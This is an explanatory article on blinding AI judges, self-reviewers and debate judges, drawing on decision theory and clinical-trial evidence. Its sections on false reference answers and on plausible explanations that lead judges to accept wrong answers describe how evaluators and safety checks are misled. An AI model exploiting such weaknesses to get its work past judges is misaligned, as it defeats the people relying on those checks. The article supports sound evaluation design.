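# Blinding procedures for AI judges, self-critique and debate: what to hide from the evaluator and why

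## What blinding means and what AI judges do

Blinding means keeping a person or model that takes part in an evaluation from seeing some information that could bias the result. Medical researchers use it when they compare treatments, and many journals use it when they send manuscripts out for review. It has become relevant to AI because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now grade a lot of other models' output. An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses between answers. The technical literature also uses the terms "LLM-as-a-judge" and "model-graded evaluation".

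A few words placed before the material can change such a judge's score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ingredients (events, characters, settings and points of style) on a seven-point scale. An opening phrase presented each set either as the judge's own selection or as another language model's. Sets the judge had chosen averaged 4.92 when labeled as its own and 4.50 when labeled as another model's. Sets that other models had chosen averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same two labels. The ingredients were the same under both labels, so the difference of roughly 0.4 points came from the label.

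### Blinding and its near relatives

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials, defines blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people it might influence. In medicine, the hidden information is nearly always which patient received which treatment. An evaluation of AI output has more to hide, such as the author's name, the score from an earlier round, and what will happen to a model that does badly. The statement "the judge was blind" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what information the judge lacked.

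People often confuse blinding with several similar practices. One is anonymisation, which means removing names and other identifying marks from a text. This can blind a judge to authorship, but a characteristic style may still reveal the author. Anonymisation also doesn't hide information outside the text, such as an earlier grade.

Randomising the order of answers addresses position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two remedies. The cautious one is to run the judge twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. The other is to assign the positions at random. Neither remedy hides the order, since the judge still reads one answer before the other. Random placement spreads the bias evenly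 across the competitors, so it tends to cancel out when averaged over many comparisons, but position may still decide any single verdict.

Judges are independent, in the everyday sense, when each reaches a verdict without learning what the others decided. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American standard for journal publishing, uses "independent review" for the traditional arrangement in which a reviewer communicates only with the editor. It lists separately the arrangement in which reviewers can read one another's reports before making a recommendation. This kind of independence requires blinding judges only to each other's verdicts, so two independent reviewers may both know who wrote the paper.

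Statisticians use "independent" more strictly, for judges whose errors do not tend to coincide. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats this independence as a property to measure in any "jury" of AI judges that decides by majority vote. Copies of one model can share a weakness, and hiding their votes from one another does not remove it.

Finally, an evaluator can leave the information in view and tell the judge to ignore it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested a warning that asked the judge to disregard the metadata printed beside an answer, including a score from an earlier attempt. Whether such a warning works has to be tested, and the result may differ between models. If the evaluator deletes the score instead, the judge never sees it and so cannot anchor on it.

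### Who can be blind, and to what

A clinical trial can blind its participants, the staff who treat them, the people who collect data, the assessors who decide whether a patient improved, and the analysts. The reasons differ by role. Patients who know they have the new drug may respond more favourably. An assessor who knows this may interpret an ambiguous symptom in the drug's favour, and an analyst may choose time points or exclusions that make the drug look better.

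The same division applies to AI, where the main parties to blind are the model under test, the judge and the analyst. Researchers can hide the scoring criteria from the model, or the fact that it is being tested. They can withhold the author's identity from the judge. The analyst who turns the verdicts into a ranking can work with code names until the method of analysis is final. Unmasking means revealing the hidden information after a judgment is recorded. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, people ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the better reply. According to Zheng and colleagues, the site discloses the models' names only after the vote.

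Sometimes the judge cannot be blind. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guidance on trial protocols, notes that researchers can often blind the outcome assessors even when patients and doctors can tell the treatments apart. They cannot do so when patients report the outcome themselves, as with pain, because the patient is then the assessor. A model is in much the same position when it produces work and then reviews it in the same conversation.

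Trials also use allocation concealment, which is easy to confuse with blinding. It keeps the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get, so that they cannot steer patients towards one group. Concealment happens before assignment and is always possible, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, whereas blinding happens afterwards and is sometimes impossible. For example, volunteers will know whether a blood sample came from their ear or their thumb. The nearest equivalent to concealment in an AI evaluation is to choose which answers to submit for judging without knowing which system wrote them.

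In medicine, the term "double-blind" does not reliably tell readers who knew what. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, count eleven groups or individuals that a trial could blind, which makes 55 possible pairs. They also cite a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different accounts of who is blind in a double-blind trial. They propose replacing "single", "double" and "triple" with a table showing who was blind, to what information, by what method, and whether the blinding held.

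In peer review, the term is more definite and refers to hiding people's identities rather than treatment groups. Single-blind review hides the reviewer's name from the author. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, but the editor knows both. Triple-blind review also hides both names from the deciding editor. NISO keeps these distinctions but replaces "blind" with "anonymized" because some readers find "blind" ableist. A "double-blind" AI evaluation could mean the medical or the editorial sense, so it is clearer to use the plain form that Lang and Stroup recommend and state, for example, that the analyst received the author's name but the judge did not.

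### Judges, critics, self-reviewers and debate judges

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model to get a response. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including any earlier conversation. A conversation turn is one message from either the user or the model, which developers call the assistant. A rubric is the written criteria for a judgment. Blinding an AI evaluator mostly means controlling what enters its context window, although the model may still infer a missing fact from what remains.

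A judge, in the strict sense, gives a verdict, either by scoring one answer alone (pointwise judging) or by choosing the better of two (pairwise judging). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, prints typical templates for both. In the pointwise template, the judge receives a question and a response, reasons step by step, and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. In the pairwise template, it receives two responses, marked A and B, and says which is better. Either format can also include a reference answer, a solution the developer already trusts, which helps when the judge may not know the facts.

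Comparing *n* systems in pairs takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so ten systems need 45, while pointwise judging needs only ten scores. But Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss fine differences between two answers and are likely to shift more when the developer replaces the judge model. Some tasks require a particular format. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which concerns the grading of students' mathematical solutions, uses pointwise judging because a grader has to give each student a mark, including partial credit, against a rubric and a reference answer.

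The rest of the judge's prompt depends on the software. In Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the standard grader receives the question, the criterion for a correct answer, the answer and some instructions. It doesn't receive the conversation history by default, but a developer can include it with a single setting. The study by Kapetanovic and colleagues started from a similarly minimal prompt (task, answer and rubric) and in one condition added a short block with an attempt number and a previous score.

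A critic looks for faults in a piece of work but doesn't necessarily give the verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to write comments on problems in computer code, and human evaluators used those comments to make their own assessments. A critic needs to see the task and the work. If a blind judge then reads the critic's report, information stays hidden from the judge only if the report leaves it out.

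Self-review is a model's assessment of its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms. The model may write and rate the work in a single response, or write it in one turn and rate it in a later turn when the user asks. In the third form, the developer presents the work as part of the user's message in a fresh context, a new session without the conversation that produced it. The text under review can be identical in all three, with only the surrounding context changed.

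Self-review prompts often include extra material on purpose. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) describes a self-critique procedure that gives the model the original problem, its own faulty code, a list of common bug types and the compiler's error messages. These messages are part of the code's production history, but they are also direct evidence of whether it works, which the model would lose if it saw only the code.

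A debate judge, who may be a person or a model, decides which of two arguing AIs defends the correct answer. The judge typically has the question, the two competing answers and a transcript of the arguments, but may lack a source document that the debaters can consult. The arguments are there for the judge to learn from. Some researchers also use "debate" for a procedure in which several judges argue with one another about a verdict and, by design, read each other's votes. Yang and colleagues, for example, pair two judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal.

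### Where the verdicts go

Many verdicts are used in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark usually reports an average over many items, so errors that affect all competitors equally do limited harm, but a bias towards one competitor directly affects the ranking. Other uses depend on individual verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the AI judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, gives the example of safety review, where someone has to decide whether to flag a particular response and averaging cannot correct a mistake.

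Verdicts also serve as rewards in training, which are numbers that an algorithm uses to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. A pointwise judge's score can be used directly as the reward, but with a pairwise judge the developer has to calculate the reward from comparisons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) generates several outputs for the same instruction and rewards each according to its average win rate against the others. If a judge is consistently biased, the model trained on its verdicts learns that bias.

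The remaining uses are closer to everyday operations. Coding agents review their own pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), and a favourable review can lead to approval. Assistants that operate email or other tools may have to rate the safety of an action before carrying it out. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pointwise judge that decides, at every step of a running system, whether the next step goes ahead.

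### What an evaluator may see

In these settings, evaluators tend to receive information about the circumstances of a piece of work as well as the work itself. A score from one round stays in the context window for the next. A program passes the author's justification along with the code. Developers sometimes tell the judge what its verdict is for, and *Context Over Content* (2026) examines judges whose instructions mention that a verdict may lead to retraining or decommissioning. An evaluator can receive seven kinds of information besides the task, the rubric and the work.

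| Information | What it may look like | Where it is likely to turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A model's name; the words "your own selection"; the work's position in the assistant's turn | Labelled comparisons; self-review |
| Production history | Earlier drafts, failed attempts, error messages, the conversation behind the work | Self-review; judges with access to the full conversation |
| Earlier scores | An attempt number with a previous grade | Repeated grading of revised work |
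| Other judges' votes | A tally, or another judge's written verdict | Panels that deliberate; debates between judges |
| Consequences | A notice that a poor result may lead to retraining | Instructions that explain the purpose of the evaluation |
| Explanations | The author's reasoning, comments in code, a debater's arguments | Code review; critics' reports; debate |
| Reference answer | A worked solution, or the facts that a correct answer must contain | Grading of mathematics and factual questions |

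## When hiding information improves a judgment

The case for hiding any of these seven kinds of information depends on how real AI judges differ from an ideal reasoner, and on what the verdict is for. In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved a well-known result in decision theory, that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision. If AI judges were ideal reasoners, developers should show them everything.

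### Good's theorem and its assumptions

Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, retold in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). A bettor can assign a horse one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. Both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that the bettor can expect to gain at least as much by acting on the second as on the first. Torsell finds forerunners of this answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

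The proof is short. Suppose a person has to choose one of several acts *A*, and can first make an observation with possible outcomes *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. Let *P*(*E*ₖ) be the probability of an outcome and *U*(*A* | *E*ₖ) the expected utility of an act given that outcome, meaning the average value of its consequences weighted by their probabilities. The two options are then worth:

- choosing now: the maximum over *A* of Σₖ *P*(*E*ₖ) *U*(*A* | *E*ₖ)
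- observing first: Σₖ *P*(*E*ₖ) × the maximum over *A* of *U*(*A* | *E*ₖ)

Someone who observes before choosing can pick the best act for each outcome instead of one act for all of them. Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem's inequality, on which choosing now has no higher expected utility than observing first, follows because the maximum of an average can never exceed the average of the maxima.

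Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, illustrates this with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 20%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. Without further information, carrying it has an expected utility of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so it is better to leave it at home. A falling barometer raises the chance of rain to 95%, and carrying the umbrella then has an expected utility of 2.8. If the barometer hasn't fallen, the chance is 15% and it is better to leave the umbrella at home. These figures imply that the barometer falls on one day in sixteen, so looking at the barometer raises expected utility from 0 to 2.8/16, or 0.175.

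Ahmed and Salow list the proof's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. Making the observation must take no time or money and must not cause the reasoner to miss other opportunities. It must also not change any event that the act's success depends on. The reasoner must maximise expected utility and must conditionalise, which means replacing the old probability of a hypothesis with its probability given the new evidence. She must also know in advance that she will do both.

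Philosophers have built counterexamples by relaxing these assumptions. In one that Schwarz discusses, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography would rather not learn who the villain is before choosing, because knowing would spoil the novel. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, a glance shows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the glance wrongly supports "even". When the hand is at an even position, a glance wrongly supports "odd" in the same way. Someone betting on odd or even would therefore do better not to look. This case is controversial because it assumes that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they received.

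Ahmed and Salow cite Geanakoplos (1989), who showed that the theorem can break down when people process information imperfectly, for example by taking a signal at face value, thinking wishfully or clinging to old beliefs. This more ordinary kind of failure matters most for AI judges, and it includes giving an author's name too much weight.

Another difference is that Good's reasoner decides what she herself will look at, whereas in an AI evaluation a developer decides what the judge will see. The developer can withhold a fact from the judge and combine it with the verdict afterwards. Good's theorem is a reason for the developer not to discard the fact, but it doesn't follow that the judge should see it.

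### The case for blinding in four premises

The argument for hiding a piece of information from a judge needs four premises:

1. The information is no part of what the judge is assessing.
2. The judge cannot disregard it at will.
3. The developer can in fact remove it.
4. The information lost is worth less than the bias removed.

In *No Peeking*, a defence of blind peer review, Ballantyne and Celniker call information task-irrelevant when it is not good evidence for answering the evaluator's question. The same fact can be irrelevant at one stage and relevant at the next. For instance, a study's results should not influence a reviewer assessing its methods, but the reviewer needs them to assess its conclusions.

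An author's name is harder to classify because it may be evidence of a paper's quality without being part of it. Ballantyne and Celniker imagine a reviewer who knows that 95% of an author's past papers were good, but who judges papers correctly less than 95% of the time. This reviewer would do better to trust the author's record. But they argue that real reviewers cannot tell when they are in this position, because teams and topics change, published records omit failed projects, and good researchers may lower their standards after promotion.

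This reply is only partly convincing for AI. A company that logs every answer a model gives has a record that includes the failures, but that record goes out of date as soon as the developer releases a new version under the same name.

Schurz offers a firmer basis for the premise with the example of a factory hiring for a wood-chipping job that requires physical strength. Men are stronger on average, so an applicant's sex helps to predict performance. But if strength is what matters and the factory measures it directly, sex adds nothing to the prediction. Statisticians say that the direct evidence "screens off" the indirect evidence. Similarly, when an AI judge can run a program against thorough tests, hiding the programmer's name removes almost no useful information. A judge that can only read a long answer on a subject it knows poorly has much weaker direct evidence, so the writer's name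 may still help it predict the answer's quality.

Judges often fail to ignore a fact when told to, which supports the second premise. A developer might instead leave the information in, measure the resulting bias and subtract it. Some statistical methods do this by using a small number of trusted labels to correct a large number of AI verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of trusted labels required by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 trusted labels without an AI judge would then still need at least 500 with one. Labs face this situation when they test a new model that may be better than any available judge. Subtracting the average bias also leaves errors in individual verdicts if the bias is larger for some answers than for others.

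As for the third premise, evaluators can sometimes work out what has been hidden. Ballantyne and Celniker cite a review of studies in which masking authors' identities succeeded between 53% and 79% of the time. Imperfect masking can still help. Suppose a judge adds *b* to the score of an author it favours and guesses the author of an unsigned answer correctly three times in four. If it subtracts *b* whenever it guesses wrong, the favoured author's average advantage is 0.75*b* − 0.25*b*, or half of what it would be if the name were shown. Some information cannot be removed without damaging the work. For example, a judge of mathematical proofs has to see the reasoning, because a proof consists of its reasoning.

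The fourth premise depends on a balance of quantities that varies from case to case. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports that, at one academic conference, reviewers' scores predicted later publication about equally well whether or not the reviewers knew who the authors were. Knowing this evidently added little there. Schurz, however, doubts that suppressing information is ever the real solution. He measures unfairness by counting the pairs of candidates in which the less competent one is preferred. When employers know little about candidates' actual abilities, choosing at random usually increases this count and lowers the expected quality of the person hired. He recommends collecting more direct evidence instead. That is good advice for AI evaluation too, and it is compatible with blinding, because a judge with better direct evidence loses less when the developer hides the rest.

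Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, give a reason for blinding that applies even when the evaluator is unbiased. In their economic model, an evaluator sees an imperfect signal of a project's quality and decides beforehand whether she will also see its author's ability. She cannot commit in advance to a standard for acceptance. If she sees ability, she is too lenient with high-ability authors and too strict with low-ability ones, compared with the standard that best balances choosing good projects against encouraging effort. Both groups then have less reason to work hard, the first because they can count on their reputation and the second because they expect rejection whatever they submit.

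Blind review holds everyone to the same standard, which often improves incentives but discards information that would help with selection. The evaluator in the model prefers blind review when most authors have high ability, when they value acceptance highly, or when the quality signal is precise. She prefers informed review in the opposite cases. Good's theorem does not apply because her decision to look at authors' identities affects how hard they work, and so the quality of what she judges.

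### What an author's name is worth

A numerical example illustrates the fourth premise. Two authors submit the same number of answers. The first author's answers have a mean quality of +0.5 and the second's −0.5, and each author's answers have a variance of 1. The judge's impression of each answer equals its true quality plus a random error, also with a variance of 1.

A blind judge does not know which author wrote the answer. Across both authors, quality has a variance of 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from the difference between their means. The best linear estimate multiplies the judge's impression by 1.25/(1.25 + 1), or 0.556. This shrinks it towards the overall mean of zero, because a very good or very bad impression is likely to be partly error. The estimate's error variance (average squared error) is 1.25 × 1/(1.25 + 1), also 0.556.

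A judge that knows the author can do better by averaging that author's mean and the impression. Good's theorem predicts that knowing the name helps, and here it lowers the error variance by 10%, to 1 × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

Now suppose the informed judge is also biased. After making the correct adjustment, it adds *b* to every estimate for one author and subtracts *b* from every estimate for the other. Its average squared error becomes 0.5 + *b*². The blind judge's error is 0.556, so the blind judge is more accurate when *b*² exceeds 0.056, or when *b* exceeds about 0.24.

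This threshold depends on how well the judge can read the work itself:

| Error variance of the judge's impression | Average squared error, blind | Average squared error, informed and unbiased | Bias above which blind is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.200 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.39 |

When a judge can assess the work accurately, knowing the author's name helps so little that even a small bias outweighs the benefit. Taylor and Yildirim also found that the case for blind review is stronger when reviewers can judge quality precisely, although their model concerns authors' incentives, which the model here leaves out.

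Now suppose the reputations are out of date, and both authors produce answers with a mean quality of zero. The informed judge has no bias beyond the old reputations, but half of each estimate still comes from them. It therefore reports an average of +0.25 for one author and −0.25 for the other, a gap of 0.5 between equally good authors. Its average squared error also rises to 0.563, so it is now less accurate than the blind judge, whose error is 0.506.

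Even when the reputations are accurate, the informed judge's estimates for two equally good answers, one from each author, differ by 0.5 on average. This is reasonable for a single decision, since an impressive answer from the weaker author is more likely to have been overrated by chance. It is a problem when comparing the authors, because the estimates already depend on an assumed difference between them. Averaging a blind judge's unadjusted impressions avoids this. The average gap between the authors is then 1 if the old reputations still hold and 0 if the authors have become equal.

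A benchmark that ranks models therefore has good reason to hide their names. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer may want to use the author's record. In the example, they can note down the judge's blind impression and then average it with the author's mean, without showing the judge the author's record. This gives the same error variance as the informed judge, 0.5, and the judge cannot add its own bias about the author.

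### Reference answers

Developers give a judge a reference answer for it to use, so the first premise is usually false and the case for showing the reference is strong. But the reference may be wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with thirteen judges and four sets of factual questions. For each question, they took the original reference and a false substitute, and generated one candidate answer to match each. They asked the judge whether a candidate was correct according to the reference provided. With the original references, nearly all the accuracy figures they list for seven of the judges are above 90%.

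The false references were of two main types, random and plausible. A random reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so for a question about the best goalkeeper it might name someone who never played football. GPT-5 wrote the plausible references, which might name a different famous goalkeeper. The table shows, for some of the judges, how often their verdicts agreed with the false reference. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA contains mostly "who" questions.

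| Judge | Random, SciQ | Plausible, SciQ | Plausible, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.2% | 78.8% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3% | 72.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 85.2% | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% | 99.7% |

Lee and colleagues count a judge's agreement with the reference as success. This is reasonable because facts change, and a judge should be able to apply an updated reference that contradicts its training. But if the reference is wrong, the same percentages measure how often the judge repeats the mistake. GPT-5 followed instructions best, so it would also be the most likely to reject a true answer when the reference is wrong.

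Among the other judges, resistance to false references seems to come from their own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the drop in agreement almost disappeared. This is poor protection, because developers most need a reference on questions the judge can't answer correctly, where it is also least able to detect an error in the reference. Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem.

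Real references are often incomplete rather than false. In development data for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on references wrongly accepted only 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference list lacked a valid answer. The study also examined 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked as incorrect but human annotators found factually correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with facts retrieved from elsewhere gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. Judges could therefore usually trust a match with the reference, but they needed additional evidence to check a mismatch.

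For open-ended writing, the reference may even be worse than the answer being judged. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a writing benchmark from texts by professional authors, then compared those texts blind with outputs from three models. A model's version won in 10.5% of cases and replaced the human text as the reference. A judge that treats every departure from the original reference as a fault would have penalised those better versions. To estimate how often this happens, developers need human verdicts on the answers themselves, such as the correctness labels in the dataset that accompanies *No Free Labels*.

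### Explanations that come with an answer

An explanation may point to evidence the judge would otherwise miss, or it may make a wrong answer sound right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated these effects using questions about images, including medical scans and charts. Their main set had 180 questions, each with one proposed answer; 96 of these answers were wrong and 84 were right. Fourteen judges rated the answers on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. For each question, the researchers showed the judges the same image, question and answer, and changed only the explanation.

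The judges rejected on average 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 29.7% when they saw a plain justification, and 28.6% when they saw step-by-step reasoning. When the arguments used deliberate persuasion techniques, the judges rejected 29.9%, about the same as with a plain justification. Across 41 techniques, the ones that raters found more persuasive in style did not mislead the judges more.

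Explanations also made judges less likely to reject right answers, lowering that rate from 23.3% to about 12%. Cai and colleagues interpreted the two changes together using signal detection theory, which separately measures a judge's discriminability (how well it tells right answers from wrong ones) and its decision criterion (how much it takes for the judge to accept an answer). Explanations clearly made judges more lenient, moving the criterion towards acceptance by an average of 0.39 to 0.45 standard units depending on the type of explanation. There was no clear change in discriminability on average.

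Two control conditions suggest that the content of the explanation made judges more lenient. Generic explanatory text with nothing specific to the question made them very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Even judges that had called an answer definitely incorrect accepted it in 36% to 39% of cases when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when given the generic text.

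Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because judges accepted more wrong answers but also nearly enough additional right ones to make up for them. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the change. It would matter a great deal in a safety check, where accepting a bad answer may be much worse than rejecting a good one. It could also distort a comparison between a system that explains its answers and one that doesn't, because judges would be more lenient toward the first.

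Seeing explanations made the eight open-source judges about 20 percentage points less likely to reject wrong answers, but two proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more of them. Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions. Warning judges to be careful, or having them solve the question first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

Hiding the explanation loses little in tasks like these, because the judge can see the image itself and explanations did not clearly improve its ability to tell right answers from wrong. This result doesn't apply when the judge is assessing the explanation itself, such as a proof or a student's working. It may not apply to long documents either, where an explanation can direct the judge to a passage it would not have found alone. In these cases, the developer can ask the judge for one verdict on the answer alone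 and another after it has read the explanation. Comparing the two verdicts shows how much the explanation changed the judgment, and doing this on a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong shows whether the explanation made the judgment more accurate.

### A source's track record in fact-checking

A source's track record is the most difficult of the three examples because its relevance depends on the judge's task. It can be excellent evidence that a claim is true, so it is relevant when the judge has to decide whether to believe a claim and has only a limited ability to check it. But it is irrelevant, in Ballantyne and Celniker's sense, if the task is to decide whether an article's citations support what it says.

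Suppose a source's claims are true 95% of the time, and a judge's own checks are right 80% of the time for true and false claims alike. If a check marks one of the source's claims as false, the odds that the claim is true fall by a factor of four, from 19:1 to 4.75:1. An ideal reasoner who knows the source's record would still consider the claim about 83% likely to be true. A blind judge who starts from even odds would put it at 20%.

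The informed reasoner judges 95% of this source's claims correctly, and the blind judge 80%. But the informed reasoner accepts everything the source publishes, because a single failed check is never enough to outweigh the source's record, so it catches none of the false claims. The blind judge catches four out of five of them but wrongly flags a fifth of the true ones. A reader deciding what to believe should therefore use the record, while an editor looking for the source's mistakes should hide it from the person or model doing the checking.

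A more reliable check reduces the conflict, which fits Schurz's argument about direct evidence. If the judge's checks were right 99% of the time, a failed check would lower the probability that the claim is true to about 16%, even for this source. The judge would then flag nearly all false claims whether or not it knew the source's record.

If a fact-checking system calculates a source's reliability record from its own past verdicts, and those verdicts already took the source's reputation into account, the record will tend to confirm that reputation. In the example, the informed reasoner accepts every claim, so the source's measured reliability would rise from 95% to 100% even though what it publishes hasn't changed. Checking each claim blind, and adding the record only after the result is saved, prevents this loop.

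## What blinding has achieved in clinical trials and peer review

Only measurement can show whether hiding a fact from a judge removes more error than it adds, and the longest record of such measurements comes from clinical trials and peer review. In 1784, long before the first randomised trials, a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin and Antoine Lavoisier used blindfolds to test "animal magnetism", the healing force that Franz Mesmer claimed to control, on people who said they could feel it. The subjects reacted when they wrongly believed a magnetiser was working on them, and felt nothing when he worked without their knowledge. In the British streptomycin trial of 1948, the specialists who read the X-rays did not know which tuberculosis patients had received the drug. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton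 and colleagues, 2020) dates blinding's acceptance as a standard method to about 1950 and cites an estimate that about 60% of trials use it in some form.

### Two assessors for the same patient

The best-known demonstration comes from a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis. One group of patients received infusions of cyclophosphamide, which suppresses the immune system, together with the steroid prednisone. A second group received weekly plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the blood, along with oral cyclophosphamide and prednisone. A third received a sham exchange and placebo medication. Two neurologists examined the patient at each assessment, and only one of them knew the treatment.

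*The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 1994) compared the scores given by blinded and unblinded neurologists. The blinded neurologists found neither treatment better than placebo. The unblinded neurologists' scores showed an apparent benefit from plasma exchange at 6, 12 and 24 months, so without blinding the trial could have produced false evidence that the treatment worked.

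In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) gathered 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each set of assessors, they divided the odds of failure in the treated group by the odds of failure in the control group, giving an odds ratio that favours the treatment when it is below 1. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. This "ratio of odds ratios" averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). By this measure, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 36%.

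Unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by misjudging very few patients. In the typical trial, changing the verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the difference between blinded and unblinded assessments. Suppose a trial has 100 treated and 100 control patients, and a blinded assessor finds 20 failures in each group, so the odds ratio is 1. An unblinded assessor agrees, except that she counts six of the treated group's failures as successes. The odds of failure in the treated group fall from 20/80 to 14/86, and the odds ratio falls to 0.65. The treatment now looks effective, although the two assessors agreed about 97% of the patients.

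Developers often validate an AI judge by how often it agrees with human labels. The agreement rate reflects how many errors the judge makes but not which side they favour, so a judge could score well and still badly distort a comparison. In the real trials, the unblinded assessors were more lenient towards the treated groups, where they recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors, compared with 18% fewer in the control groups.

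The bias also varied widely, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4 in individual trials. In one trial, which compared a new oral drug for an eye infection with the established intravenous version, the unblinded assessors strongly favoured the intravenous version. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using their average as a correction factor. They are also cautious about the multiple sclerosis trial, because the effect appeared for only one of the two treatments and was inconsistent over time. For the yes-or-no outcome they took from that trial, the ratio was 0.81 (interval 0.40 to 1.61), and reclassifying two of 140 patients would have eliminated the difference.

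*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports that unblinded assessors also exaggerated benefits on subjective rating scales, by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.40). The bias may be larger when patients report their own symptoms. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to blinded and unblinded parts of the same study. In trials of complementary and alternative medicine, the lack of blinding exaggerated patient-reported benefits by 0.56 standard deviations.

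### Why MetaBLIND found no average effect

Moustgaard's own study, MetaBLIND, compared blinded and unblinded trials within 142 meta-analyses, covering 1,153 trials. A meta-analysis pools trials of similar treatments for the same condition, and many include both kinds of trial. MetaBLIND found no clear average difference between the two kinds, regardless of who was blinded.

| Who was or was not blind | Comparison | Evidence | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
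|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors, mostly subjective outcomes | Same patients | 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Assessors, subjective outcomes | Different trials | 397 trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Patients reporting their own outcomes | Different trials | 132 trials | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Staff whose decisions were the outcome, such as readmission | Different trials | 173 trials | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |

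The intervals of the first two results overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 10%, for instance, would be compatible with both, even though they look contradictory. The true average may also differ between the two sets of trials. Fifteen of Hróbjartsson's 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure and only five tested drugs, whereas about half of the trials in the corresponding MetaBLIND comparison tested drugs.

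Comparing different trials also mixes the effect of blinding with the effects of other differences between them. For example, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. Such differences should make unblinded trials look too favourable, so they can't explain why MetaBLIND found no difference. But Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials which imitate everyday practice, by admitting a wide range of patients and enforcing the treatment loosely, may be less likely to use blinding and may also produce smaller real benefits. This would hide exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Blinding that fails during a trial and mistakes about who was blind would also shrink the measured difference.

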